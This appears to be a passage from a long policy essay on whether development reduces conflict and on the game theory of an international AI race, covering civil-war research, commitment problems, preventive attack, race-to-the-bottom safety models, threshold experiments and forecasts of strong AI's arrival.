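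They think income matters mainly because poor states are weak. A government with few roads, badly paid police and no reliable officials in the countryside cannot find a small band of rebels, let alone defeat it.

Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found a similar pattern in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004) but explained it differently. A young man with schooling and a decent job has more to lose by joining a rebellion, so rebels find it cheaper to recruit where people are poor and growth is slow. Their measures of grievance, such as inequality and political repression, explained much less.

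A government should start with roads, courts and honest police if Fearon and Laitin are right, or with schools and jobs if Collier and Hoeffler are. The SDGs include all of these.

*Pathways for Peace*, which the United Nations and the World Bank published in 2018, puts more weight on grievance. It argues that people often turn to violence when their group is shut out of power, land, services or justice, and that growth and poverty relief are not enough to keep the peace. It notes that several of the worst recent wars broke out in middle-income countries. Syria is one example. The two organisations estimated that better prevention would save between $5 billion and $70 billion a year. The width of that range mostly reflects how little is known about what prevention achieves.

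### Whether poverty is the cause

Poor countries have more civil wars, but war also makes countries poor, and investors may leave years before a war starts. Something else, such as weak institutions left by colonial rule, could cause both poverty and war. In *Poverty and Civil War* (2010), Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol controlled for lasting differences between countries, and the link between income and civil war disappeared.

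In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to study how income affects conflict in 41 African countries. Dry years there ruin harvests and slow growth, and war does not cause them. The study found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the next year by about half. But Antonio Ciccone reanalysed the data in 2011 and argued that the result came from measuring rainfall by its change from one year to the next. When he used the amount of rain instead, he found no robust link with conflict. Rain can also affect fighting without changing income, for example by making roads impassable.

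Even if the rainfall study is right, it shows only how sudden losses of income affect the risk of civil war, not how twenty years of steady growth would. The most likely interpretation of the evidence is that development lowers that risk, but by less than a simple comparison of rich and poor countries suggests.

### When aid feeds a conflict

Aid can also make violence worse. In *Aid Under Fire* (2014), Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied a programme in the Philippines that paid for small public works in the poorest quarter of municipalities in each province it covered. They compared municipalities that only just qualified with similar ones that only just missed out. Casualties rose sharply in those that qualified, apparently because insurgents attacked projects that would have won support for the government.

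The same three researchers later studied a trial of a Filipino programme that paid cash to poor families in randomly chosen villages. Violence fell in those villages, perhaps because a family's cash is harder to sabotage than a half-built road.

Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian raised a broader concern in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (2014). The United States sends more food abroad after a good wheat harvest, and they found more civil conflict in the countries that regularly received it. Armed groups can steal the food and sell it or feed their fighters. Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett later showed that the same result could have come from slow trends in wheat production and conflict that happened to move together for a few decades. The Philippine evidence is better because it compares neighbouring places at the same time. It also suggests that the risk depends on the form of the aid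 and how exposed it is to attack, both of which donors can choose.

### Why rich states still fight

Britain and Germany were two of the richest countries in the world in 1914, and each was among the other's best customers. Russia's new railways and growing industry were good for many Russians, but many historians think German leaders accepted war partly because they feared this development would make Russia too strong for them by about 1917.

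Superintelligence could cause a similar fear. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that growth driven by AI might promote peace by reducing scarcity and encouraging countries to become more liberal. But they point out that scholars since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth and the shifts in power that follow. China's rise out of poverty is among the greatest successes of the MDG years, and it also enabled China to compete with the United States over AI. Development and great-power rivalry can therefore increase together, although that is no reason to regret China's rise out of poverty.

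Fearon set out the general puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some peaceful deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gave three reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. They may have private information about their own strength and a motive to bluff, so both sides can expect to win. They may be fighting over something they cannot divide, though he thought this was rarely the obstacle, because one side can usually compensate the other. Or they may find a good deal that one side cannot be trusted to keep, which is called a commitment problem.

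National pride doesn't fit neatly into his list of obstacles. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an undated online essay, suggests that it could make leaders refuse to trade away any sovereignty, even when global coordination requires it.

### A promise that nobody can believe

Suppose two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in each period, such as territory, trade or influence. If they fought now, each would have a 0.5 chance of winning the prize for good, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize per period to war damage. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period to each state. Both would be better off with any peaceful split that gives B between 0.4 and 0.6.

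Now suppose A is about to take the lead in AI, after which B's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.2. Fighting later would be worth only 0.1 to B. A will know this and can offer B 0.1, because B will have no better option.

A can offer B a larger share today to keep it from attacking, but it can't offer more than the whole prize. So if B waits, it gets at most 1 now and 0.1 in each later period. If it attacks now, it gets 0.4 in every period. Let V be the value to B of all later periods together, compared with the present one. Attacking is worth 0.4 + 0.4V, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.1V. B does better by attacking when 0.3V is more than 0.6, or when V is more than 2.

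| V, the weight of the future | Attack now | Wait, and take the whole prize today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

V could easily be that large. For a government that values each year 10 per cent less than the year before, V is 9. A is also unlikely to offer the whole prize, and if it offers half, B should attack whenever V is more than a third.

A would do better to promise B a larger share later. With a V of 9, B would need to be sure of about 0.33 in each later period, even if it also got the whole prize today. That would leave A with 0.67, but once A was strong, a war would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to it. A would then gain by breaking its promise, so B has no reason to believe it now.

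Neither state is wrong about the other's strength, and the calculation doesn't depend on either being poor. Ending hunger in both countries would not change B's problem unless prosperity also gave them more to lose from war or changed what they wanted.

B's decision also depends on how likely it thinks A's lead is and how much each side would lose by fighting. With a V of 9 and the whole prize on offer today, B should wait if it thinks the chance of A's lead is 20 per cent and attack if it thinks the chance is 25 per cent. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 0.5 per period instead of 0.1, attacking now would be worth nothing to B. Most disagreement over whether AI could start a war is about these two quantities.

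### Whether AI could provoke an attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the arguments for an American race to superintelligence as arguments against it. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way to escape nuclear retaliation, China and Russia would have a strong motive to stop an American project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the same motive in their paper on deterrence by sabotage. The two rivals might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing state to avoid a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves.

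They do not claim that superintelligence would give such an advantage, and Fearon thinks it would not. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even very capable AI is unlikely to free anyone from the fear of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add cheap decoys, or even put missile submarines in a large lake. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a state could smuggle a bomb into an enemy city.

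His best example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons protect other countries in the same way, a country that used AI to grow enormously rich would still be unable to conquer China or the United States. In the worked example, B's chance of defending what it cares about most would hardly fall, and the cost of a war would be far more than 0.1.

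Fearon does not rule out two dangers. States that felt less sure of their nuclear forces would build more weapons, and leaders in a crisis might be quicker to fire if each feared the other would strike first. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, though he considers this fanciful and thinks nuclear weapons would hardly be the main worry then.

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may believe otherwise, and Young's comparison with passengers fighting over a steering wheel shows why that belief is dangerous. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that AI would cause a war only if it gave a government a new motive to attack and deterrence then failed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US government on a rival's AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever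 had it first wanted a more aggressive response. This was a game with no risk of real retaliation, so it is weak evidence of what a president would do.

Rendall and his colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which is bad for safety but makes a preventive attack less likely. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They are less confident that neither would attack if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself, since the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be especially dangerous.

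*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is the same commitment problem with the roles reversed, because once A is ahead, it is the side that will lose power if it waits. It also has better weapons. People who worry only about an attack by a desperate China may therefore be overlooking the more likely attacker.

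China may not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies develop the technology first, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. Much of China's recent record in AI fits this strategy, because its companies have stayed close behind the leaders at lower cost. But China's leaders would be comfortable with this strategy only as long as they expected to catch up.

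In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because each government is guessing about the other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that a race makes companies and governments cut corners and keep secrets. His view is more plausible, because a government that thinks it is in a race has little reason to be open.

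### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They start from the same difficulty as the worked example. Breaking a public promise would do some damage to the United States' reputation, but that damage may be trivial beside the gains from permanent dominance. They also point out that a government can change. Even if China's leaders completely trusted the current American president, they would have to wonder about the next one, and about how so much power would change either of them.

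Patell and Guest doubt that any of their measures would fully reassure a rival that is certain both that America will gain a decisive advantage and that America wants to use it. Real governments are less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up later. Each of these beliefs reduces how much reassurance the rival needs, much as a fall from 25 to 20 per cent was enough to make B wait.

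Diplomacy could supply some of that reassurance. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, and changing how the US government controls and uses AI. Their more speculative ideas would make it hard or impossible for America to abuse its lead. In theory, these are more convincing because they don't rely on anyone's good character. Other countries may also hold the US government responsible for companies it does not control. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

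In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. An attack would then achieve less, whoever was ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends resilience and mutual restraint over threats of sabotage.

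This research suggests that a war to stop a rival's AI is unlikely in any given year, but likely enough that governments can't ignore it, especially if one side appears to be pulling far ahead. The remedies concern military power, secrecy and trust, so a government could meet every SDG target on health, schooling and water without adopting any of them.

### Quarrels over what to permit

Nations may also come into conflict over brain implants, gene editing or machines that claim rights, and development is unlikely to make them agree. In the early 2000s, UN members broadly opposed cloning to produce babies, but split over cloning human embryos for research. They gave up on a treaty and in 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, while Britain and China voted against. Rich countries were on both sides,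 and poverty explained very little of the split.

But nobody went to war over cloning. Each country made its own law, and a scientist who disliked the rules could move. This is evidence against Faggella's expectation that different choices about human nature will lead to fighting.

He could answer that cloned embryos never threatened anyone's army, whereas implants might help a country's engineers design better weapons than those of a neighbour that banned them. But that would make the quarrel another commitment problem, because the neighbour would fear the power that implants gave, whatever it thought of their morality. Countries could probably live with most differences over enhancement that did not change who could defeat whom.

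### Where development could still help

AI might cause civil conflict by taking away people's work. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas studied a similar problem in Colombia in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013). When the price of coffee fell, violence rose in the areas that grew it, because coffee employs many people and their wages fell. But violence rose when the price of oil went up, because oil employs few people and the higher price meant more money for armed groups to seize.

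In a poor country with a weak government, AI could raise the risk of conflict both by cutting wages and by creating a small, rich industry worth capturing. The SDGs include targets on employment, social protection and inequality, and a government that met them would give people less reason to join an armed group. But this is an inference from evidence on coffee and oil, and the first workers to lose their jobs to AI may not live where rebels recruit. In the Philippines, more than a million people work in call centres and similar offices, mostly in cities, while the communist insurgency has long been based in the countryside.

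Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011) that ethnic groups much richer or poorer than the national average were more likely to fight. Earlier studies had found that inequality between individuals was a poor predictor of civil war. AI that impoverished clerks of every background would therefore be less dangerous than AI that enriched one region or ethnic group at the expense of another. The SDGs already call on governments to include everyone regardless of ethnicity or religion, so they cover this problem well.

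Development would also help with the threat of biological and chemical weapons built by individuals and small groups. Fearon expects AI to make these weapons easier for them to build, and among eight billion people, somebody would try. This worries him more than a war between great powers. Clinics that notice an unusual illness early and laboratories that can identify it would save lives whether the outbreak was natural or deliberate. The SDG target on early warning of health risks covers both detection and identification.

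Judging by the past record, job losses are unlikely to cause civil war in the United States or China, because both countries are rich and well policed. A more realistic concern is the effect of unemployment on their foreign policy. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) found that American politics became more polarised in the areas where competition from Chinese imports was strongest. If job losses from AI polarised politics in many more places, leaders might find it harder to offer concessions to a rival. Unemployment pay and retraining could limit public anger and leave leaders more room to negotiate.

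Angry voters might instead demand that their own government slow AI down. A slowdown would reduce the shift in power that makes a rival think of attacking. Generous support for the unemployed could weaken voters' demand for one.

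## When agreement can stop a race

Whether two rival countries can agree to slow AI down depends largely on what each government would do if it were sure the other had stopped. A government that would stop too only needs to trust its rival, and a shared goal could help create that trust. But if it would keep going in order to win, trusting its rival gives it no reason to hold back.

### Restrain or race

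Imagine two developers, which could be companies or countries, that each choose whether to restrain their AI work or race. The numbers show how good each result is for the developer making the choice:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If the payoff from racing alone is 3, each developer does best by doing whatever the other does. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Let p be the probability that one developer assigns to the other restraining. Restraining is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is best when p is at least 2/3. A public goal that both developers trust can be enough to raise p above 2/3, without inspectors or penalties. If p is below 2/3 for both developers, both will race, although each would prefer that both restrain.

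If racing alone is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint at every value of p. Even a developer that is certain its rival will restrain itself gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining, so no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

In both games the developers prefer restraining together to racing together, so a leader who wishes everyone would slow down could be playing either. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked a more useful question, which was whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Taken literally, both men described an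 assurance game. But the answer isn't binding, so someone who planned to keep racing while the others paused would give it too.

### What detection adds

A penalty can turn the second game into the first. Suppose racing alone pays 5, but others detect a lone racer with probability d and then impose a penalty worth F. Racing alone now pays 5 − dF on average, and restraint is best when p is at least 2/(1 + dF). With a penalty of 2, the results are:

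| Chance of detection (d) | Trust needed (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2/3 |

If the probability of detection is below 0.5, no level of trust is enough. If detection is certain, the developers are back in the assurance game and must still trust each other, because a developer that restrains alone gets nothing. Inspection therefore reduces the trust an agreement needs but doesn't replace it. A larger penalty can make up for weaker inspection. With the penalty F at 4, a detection rate of 0.5 also lowers the threshold to 2/3.

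The United States and China are unlikely to let anyone punish them, but each can go back to racing if it catches the other cheating. If the cheating is caught in time, both get 2, instead of 5 for the cheat and 0 for its victim. The trust needed is then 2(1 − d)/(1 + d), which is 2/3 at a detection rate of 0.5 and about 0.29 at 0.75. Better detection therefore reduces the trust needed, but only if the victim can still catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a different model and finds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for longer before deploying them, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

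Faster detection can also make a race harder to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and each fears that the other may be a "crazy type" that never will. The sooner a firm would learn that its rival has stopped, the more reason it has to wait for the rival to go first. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. As detection speeds up, it becomes impossible for the firms to stop together, and detection must then become about four times faster still before either firm will risk stopping alone. Agreeing on a date for both to stop doesn't remove the temptation to wait, so inspectors need to be very fast or the firms need to trust each other more from the start.

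Rewards can deter cheating just as penalties can. A benefit worth 2 that a competitor loses only if caught cheating deters it exactly as much as a penalty of 2. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact of this kind, in which the weaker competitor gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the competitors is neither too large nor too small.

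### How rivals talk themselves out of safety

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and many later models build on it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

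A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a slightly less careful team gains a better chance of winning but makes its own victory more dangerous. The two effects balance when safety is μ divided by e times the number of teams, or 1 if that is lower. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. The model's formulas give these risks when μ is 1, meaning that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams:

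| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity always helps. This gives some support to Faggella, since rivals with shared goals would presumably mind less if the other won. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a different model and similarly finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the weaker one uses a risky technology only if it has caught up with the leader.

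Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, except when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Knowing how capable each team is can be dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.2 therefore has a safety level of only 0.2. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but may take more risks when they discover they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

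Inspectors could still be useful, because knowing how strong a rival is raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but knowing whether it has stopped does not. An inspection that reported only whether a country had complied would give its rival much of the reassurance of a fuller inspection, with less temptation to race.

The model has serious limits. Nobody can pause or make an agreement, and every team has the same enmity towards every other. Teams choose once and never react to events. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every competitor's payoff from a disaster is zero, implying that it hurts them all equally. The results for full enmity also assume that losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, whereas most people would rather live under a rival's AI than die. The percentages in the table are therefore useful for comparing situations but don't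 estimate the actual chance of an AI disaster.

### A shared target in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether people can avoid a catastrophe by agreeing on a goal. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to twenty poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

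Before buying anything, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. The targets and pledges were not binding, which made them similar to the SDGs.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. Others knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and that a computerised spinning wheel would choose it after they had paid. These are the averages for the two main versions, with ten groups in each:

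| | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Target proposed for the group | 152 chips | 166 chips |
| Pledge per student | 14.7 chips | 15.8 chips |
| Chips the group bought | 151 | 77 |
| Groups that avoided the catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Another twenty groups played the same two versions knowing only that the catastrophe would cost each member between €10 and €20. This uncertainty made hardly any difference. All ten of these groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, and all ten that didn't know it failed. In total, 18 of 20 groups succeeded with a known threshold and none of 20 with an uncertain one. In each of the two failures with a known threshold, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

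The incentives explain most of this. If everyone else buys 15 chips and the threshold is 150, a student who buys none saves €6 but loses €15.75. The prospect of catastrophe deters cheating, so no one has to punish it. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, so a student pays €1 for a benefit of €0.20, even though the whole group gains €2. Uncertainty therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Most students with an uncertain threshold bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of those with a known threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged.

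The groups with uncertain thresholds proposed higher targets but did less. The SDGs and their results show the same pattern.

The threshold need not be known exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* predicts that groups will cooperate when uncertainty about the threshold is below a certain level and fail when it is above it. Their laboratory results strongly supported this. With the stakes of the first experiment, that level would be a range of possible thresholds about 16 chips wide, because each €1 chip within the range would then be worth roughly €1 to the player who paid for it. In other experiments, players who did not know the odds of different thresholds did even worse, though groups did better when members showed early on that they would contribute and share the burden fairly. An uncertain threshold still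 produced more cooperation than no threshold.

### Where the danger begins with AI

AI looks much more like the uncertain version. The limit that MIRI's researchers proposed would have banned a model released in January 2025, and companies have since released far more capable ones. Some people take this as proof that the limit was much too low, while others think the world has been lucky. Estimates of where the danger begins differ by far more than the 16 chips in 150 that students could tolerate. The UN's Panel could narrow the disagreement by giving governments shared evidence, but it is unlikely to find a precise line that everyone accepts.

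Two other differences make cooperation on AI harder. In the experiment, the chips were added together, so one student could make up for another who gave too little. With AI, the most advanced developer can cross a dangerous line alone, however careful the others are. The students also gained no power over each other by holding back chips, while a country that races may gain a great deal of power over others. But an agreement on advanced AI may need only two governments and a few companies, which is easier to arrange than cooperation among many equal partners. Students playing once for a few euros may also behave differently from officials who meet every year.

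Governments could choose a threshold themselves, such as a limit on computing power, so that both sides would know what counted as a violation. But crossing that threshold would not itself cause a catastrophe, so someone would have to penalize violations. Climate negotiators chose a limit of 2°C of warming in 2009 but relied on voluntary pledges, which fell well short of what was needed to meet it.

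Barrett and Dannenberg recommend designing treaties so that countries are worse off staying out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join, so once enough countries were in, the others had good reason to join too. Another treaty reduced oil spills by setting technical standards for tankers. The more countries adopt such standards, the more worthwhile it is for others to adopt them. For AI, treaty members could deny outsiders advanced chips, as MIRI's draft would, or governments of large markets could bar models that had not passed a common safety test. Either would give companies a reason to comply even if they doubted the danger. However, a market rule would do little about a secret military project, which does not depend on selling its models.

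### How dangerous the players think racing is

Whether the payoff from racing alone is 3 or 5 depends largely on how risky the racer thinks it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, calculates how high the risk must be to change the game. W is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom, both compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If the probability of doom is more than W/(W + D), a country prefers not to build alone, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. This threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if doom is only as bad as winning is good.

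The essay correctly notes that this figure does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the fear of losing still affects how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose a race carries a 20 per cent chance of doom, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least 0.44. If losing is five times as bad, that probability must be at least 0.71. Two hostile governments could therefore fail to pause even if both wanted to.

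A more elaborate model allows either state to be ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses to work on safety has none. For two equally capable states, with everything going to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three outcomes:

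- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one state has a clear lead, a fourth possibility is that the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. A shared goal would do little to prevent this, because the laggard doesn't want to stop.

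For a 15 per cent risk, mutual restraint becomes stable under the online essay's formula only once doom is 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in Roussel and colleagues' model. Their threshold is lower mainly because a state that pauses can still win safely later, so it gives up less. Neither figure is a measurement, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

Some researchers think competitors would race however large the possible catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they race as if the risk were not there. For example, a government that is sure its rival will carry on is threatened by the disaster whether it races or not, so its choice only affects who wins if there is no disaster. Fudenberg and Koh reached the opposite result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, companies only race when the risk is low,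 may race or slow down together when it is moderate, and do not all race at full speed when it is high. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends on how far the leading company is ahead of safety research, so a leader can reduce the danger by stopping, even if its rival is still catching up.

The disagreement is partly about whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer. Restraint often helps when that side is far ahead, because it delays when anyone reaches the dangerous level. It helps much less when the two sides are even, unless the other side also holds back in response.

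Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is already a trust dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* likewise rejects the view that racing is always the best reply. But governments act on the risks they believe in, and Trump's slogan that whoever wins the technology wins suggests that he thinks racing alone has a payoff of 5. Each government also has to know that the other sees the danger. Two leaders who both fear a disaster but hide their fear in public could still race into one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, expect the incentives to keep favouring speed until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks.

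Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because fear of AI has grown. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments created in 2023 and 2024. These changes are real, but the United States has since rejected global governance of AI. Greater concern among the public and scientists therefore does not reliably change a government's choice.

The same two governments can also face different incentives on different subjects. Biden and Xi's promise on nuclear weapons could be useful without inspectors, because neither side had much to gain by breaking it alone. But a government that doubts the danger of the most capable AI models has a lot to gain by secretly breaking a limit on training them. For now, such a limit would probably need detection and penalties as well as a shared goal.

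### When a state is not a single player

All these models treat a country or company as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, but their model assumes that governments guide companies' choices. In reality, a president may want restraint while an army, a company or a group of engineers carries on. Roussel and colleagues add that a party facing an election every few years may prefer a quick success to a policy that suits the country in the long run. One reader commenting on the online essay suggests that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see racing as the only chance of a much longer life.

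This objection changes the probabilities more than the reasoning. China, for example, would have to estimate whether every important American developer would comply, as well as whether the president was sincere. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the president means to restrain and a 95 per cent chance that each of five companies will then obey. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all of them restrain is 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 70 per cent, which is barely above the 2/3 needed in the first game. With eight companies it falls to about 60 per cent, so China should race, even though it still thinks each company is 95 per cent likely to obey.

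Divisions inside a country can also help. Engineers who think their employer is cheating may report it, and a legislature or a court can make it harder for a new president to abandon a promise. A secret project is easier to keep going where nobody is free to object, so an open society may find it easier to prove its restraint than a closed one. But its leaders may hesitate to sign an agreement that their own whistleblowers would enforce more strictly than their rival's would.

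A government can make its promises more believable, and an international agreement easier to reach, by first regulating its own companies. If a president is 90 per cent likely to be sincere and each of five companies is 95 per cent likely to obey, the chance that the president is sincere and all five companies obey is about 70 per cent. A law with real penalties that made each company 99 per cent likely to obey would raise that chance to about 86 per cent.

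## Whether an international effort can last forty years

A government that is 86 per cent likely to keep its promise this year must keep it again next year, and so must every government that follows. By 2066, forty years from now, the United States will have held ten more presidential elections. Governments will also have had to agree on three more fifteen-year sets of goals, because the second of these would expire in 2060.

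Small risks add up over forty years. An agreement with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in any year has only about a 45 per cent chance of lasting that long. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to be about a quarter of one per cent. Similarly, if governments were 80 per cent likely to keep AI in each new set of goals, the chance of their doing so three times in a row would be 51 per cent. Real risks vary from year to year and probably rise when the technology changes suddenly.

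### When strong AI might arrive

Forecasters disagree about when strong AI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and its dates here are from July 2026. The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*.

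| Forecast | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system holds up in a typed conversation, does well in two written tests and plays a 1980s video game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can take over all the coding at a leading AI company | About 2028 to 2032, depending on the forecaster and the edition |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
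| Institute's superforecasters | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

The only estimates before 2030 are for milestones that fall short of strong AI. The others range from the early 2030s to 2050, after the SDGs expire but well before 2066. An effort that began now would spend 34 of its forty years in a world with strong AI if the 2032 estimate is right, or 16 if the experts' date of 2050 is right. It would therefore have to manage both a race to build strong AI and the long period afterwards, when many people might have it.

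The institute's two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert thinks is 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving would be later than 2050. An effort could also spend all forty years preparing for AGI that never arrives, and it would need to stay funded throughout.

### How well people forecast over decades

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped found the institute, has spent four decades testing forecasters. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, often did better than the experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

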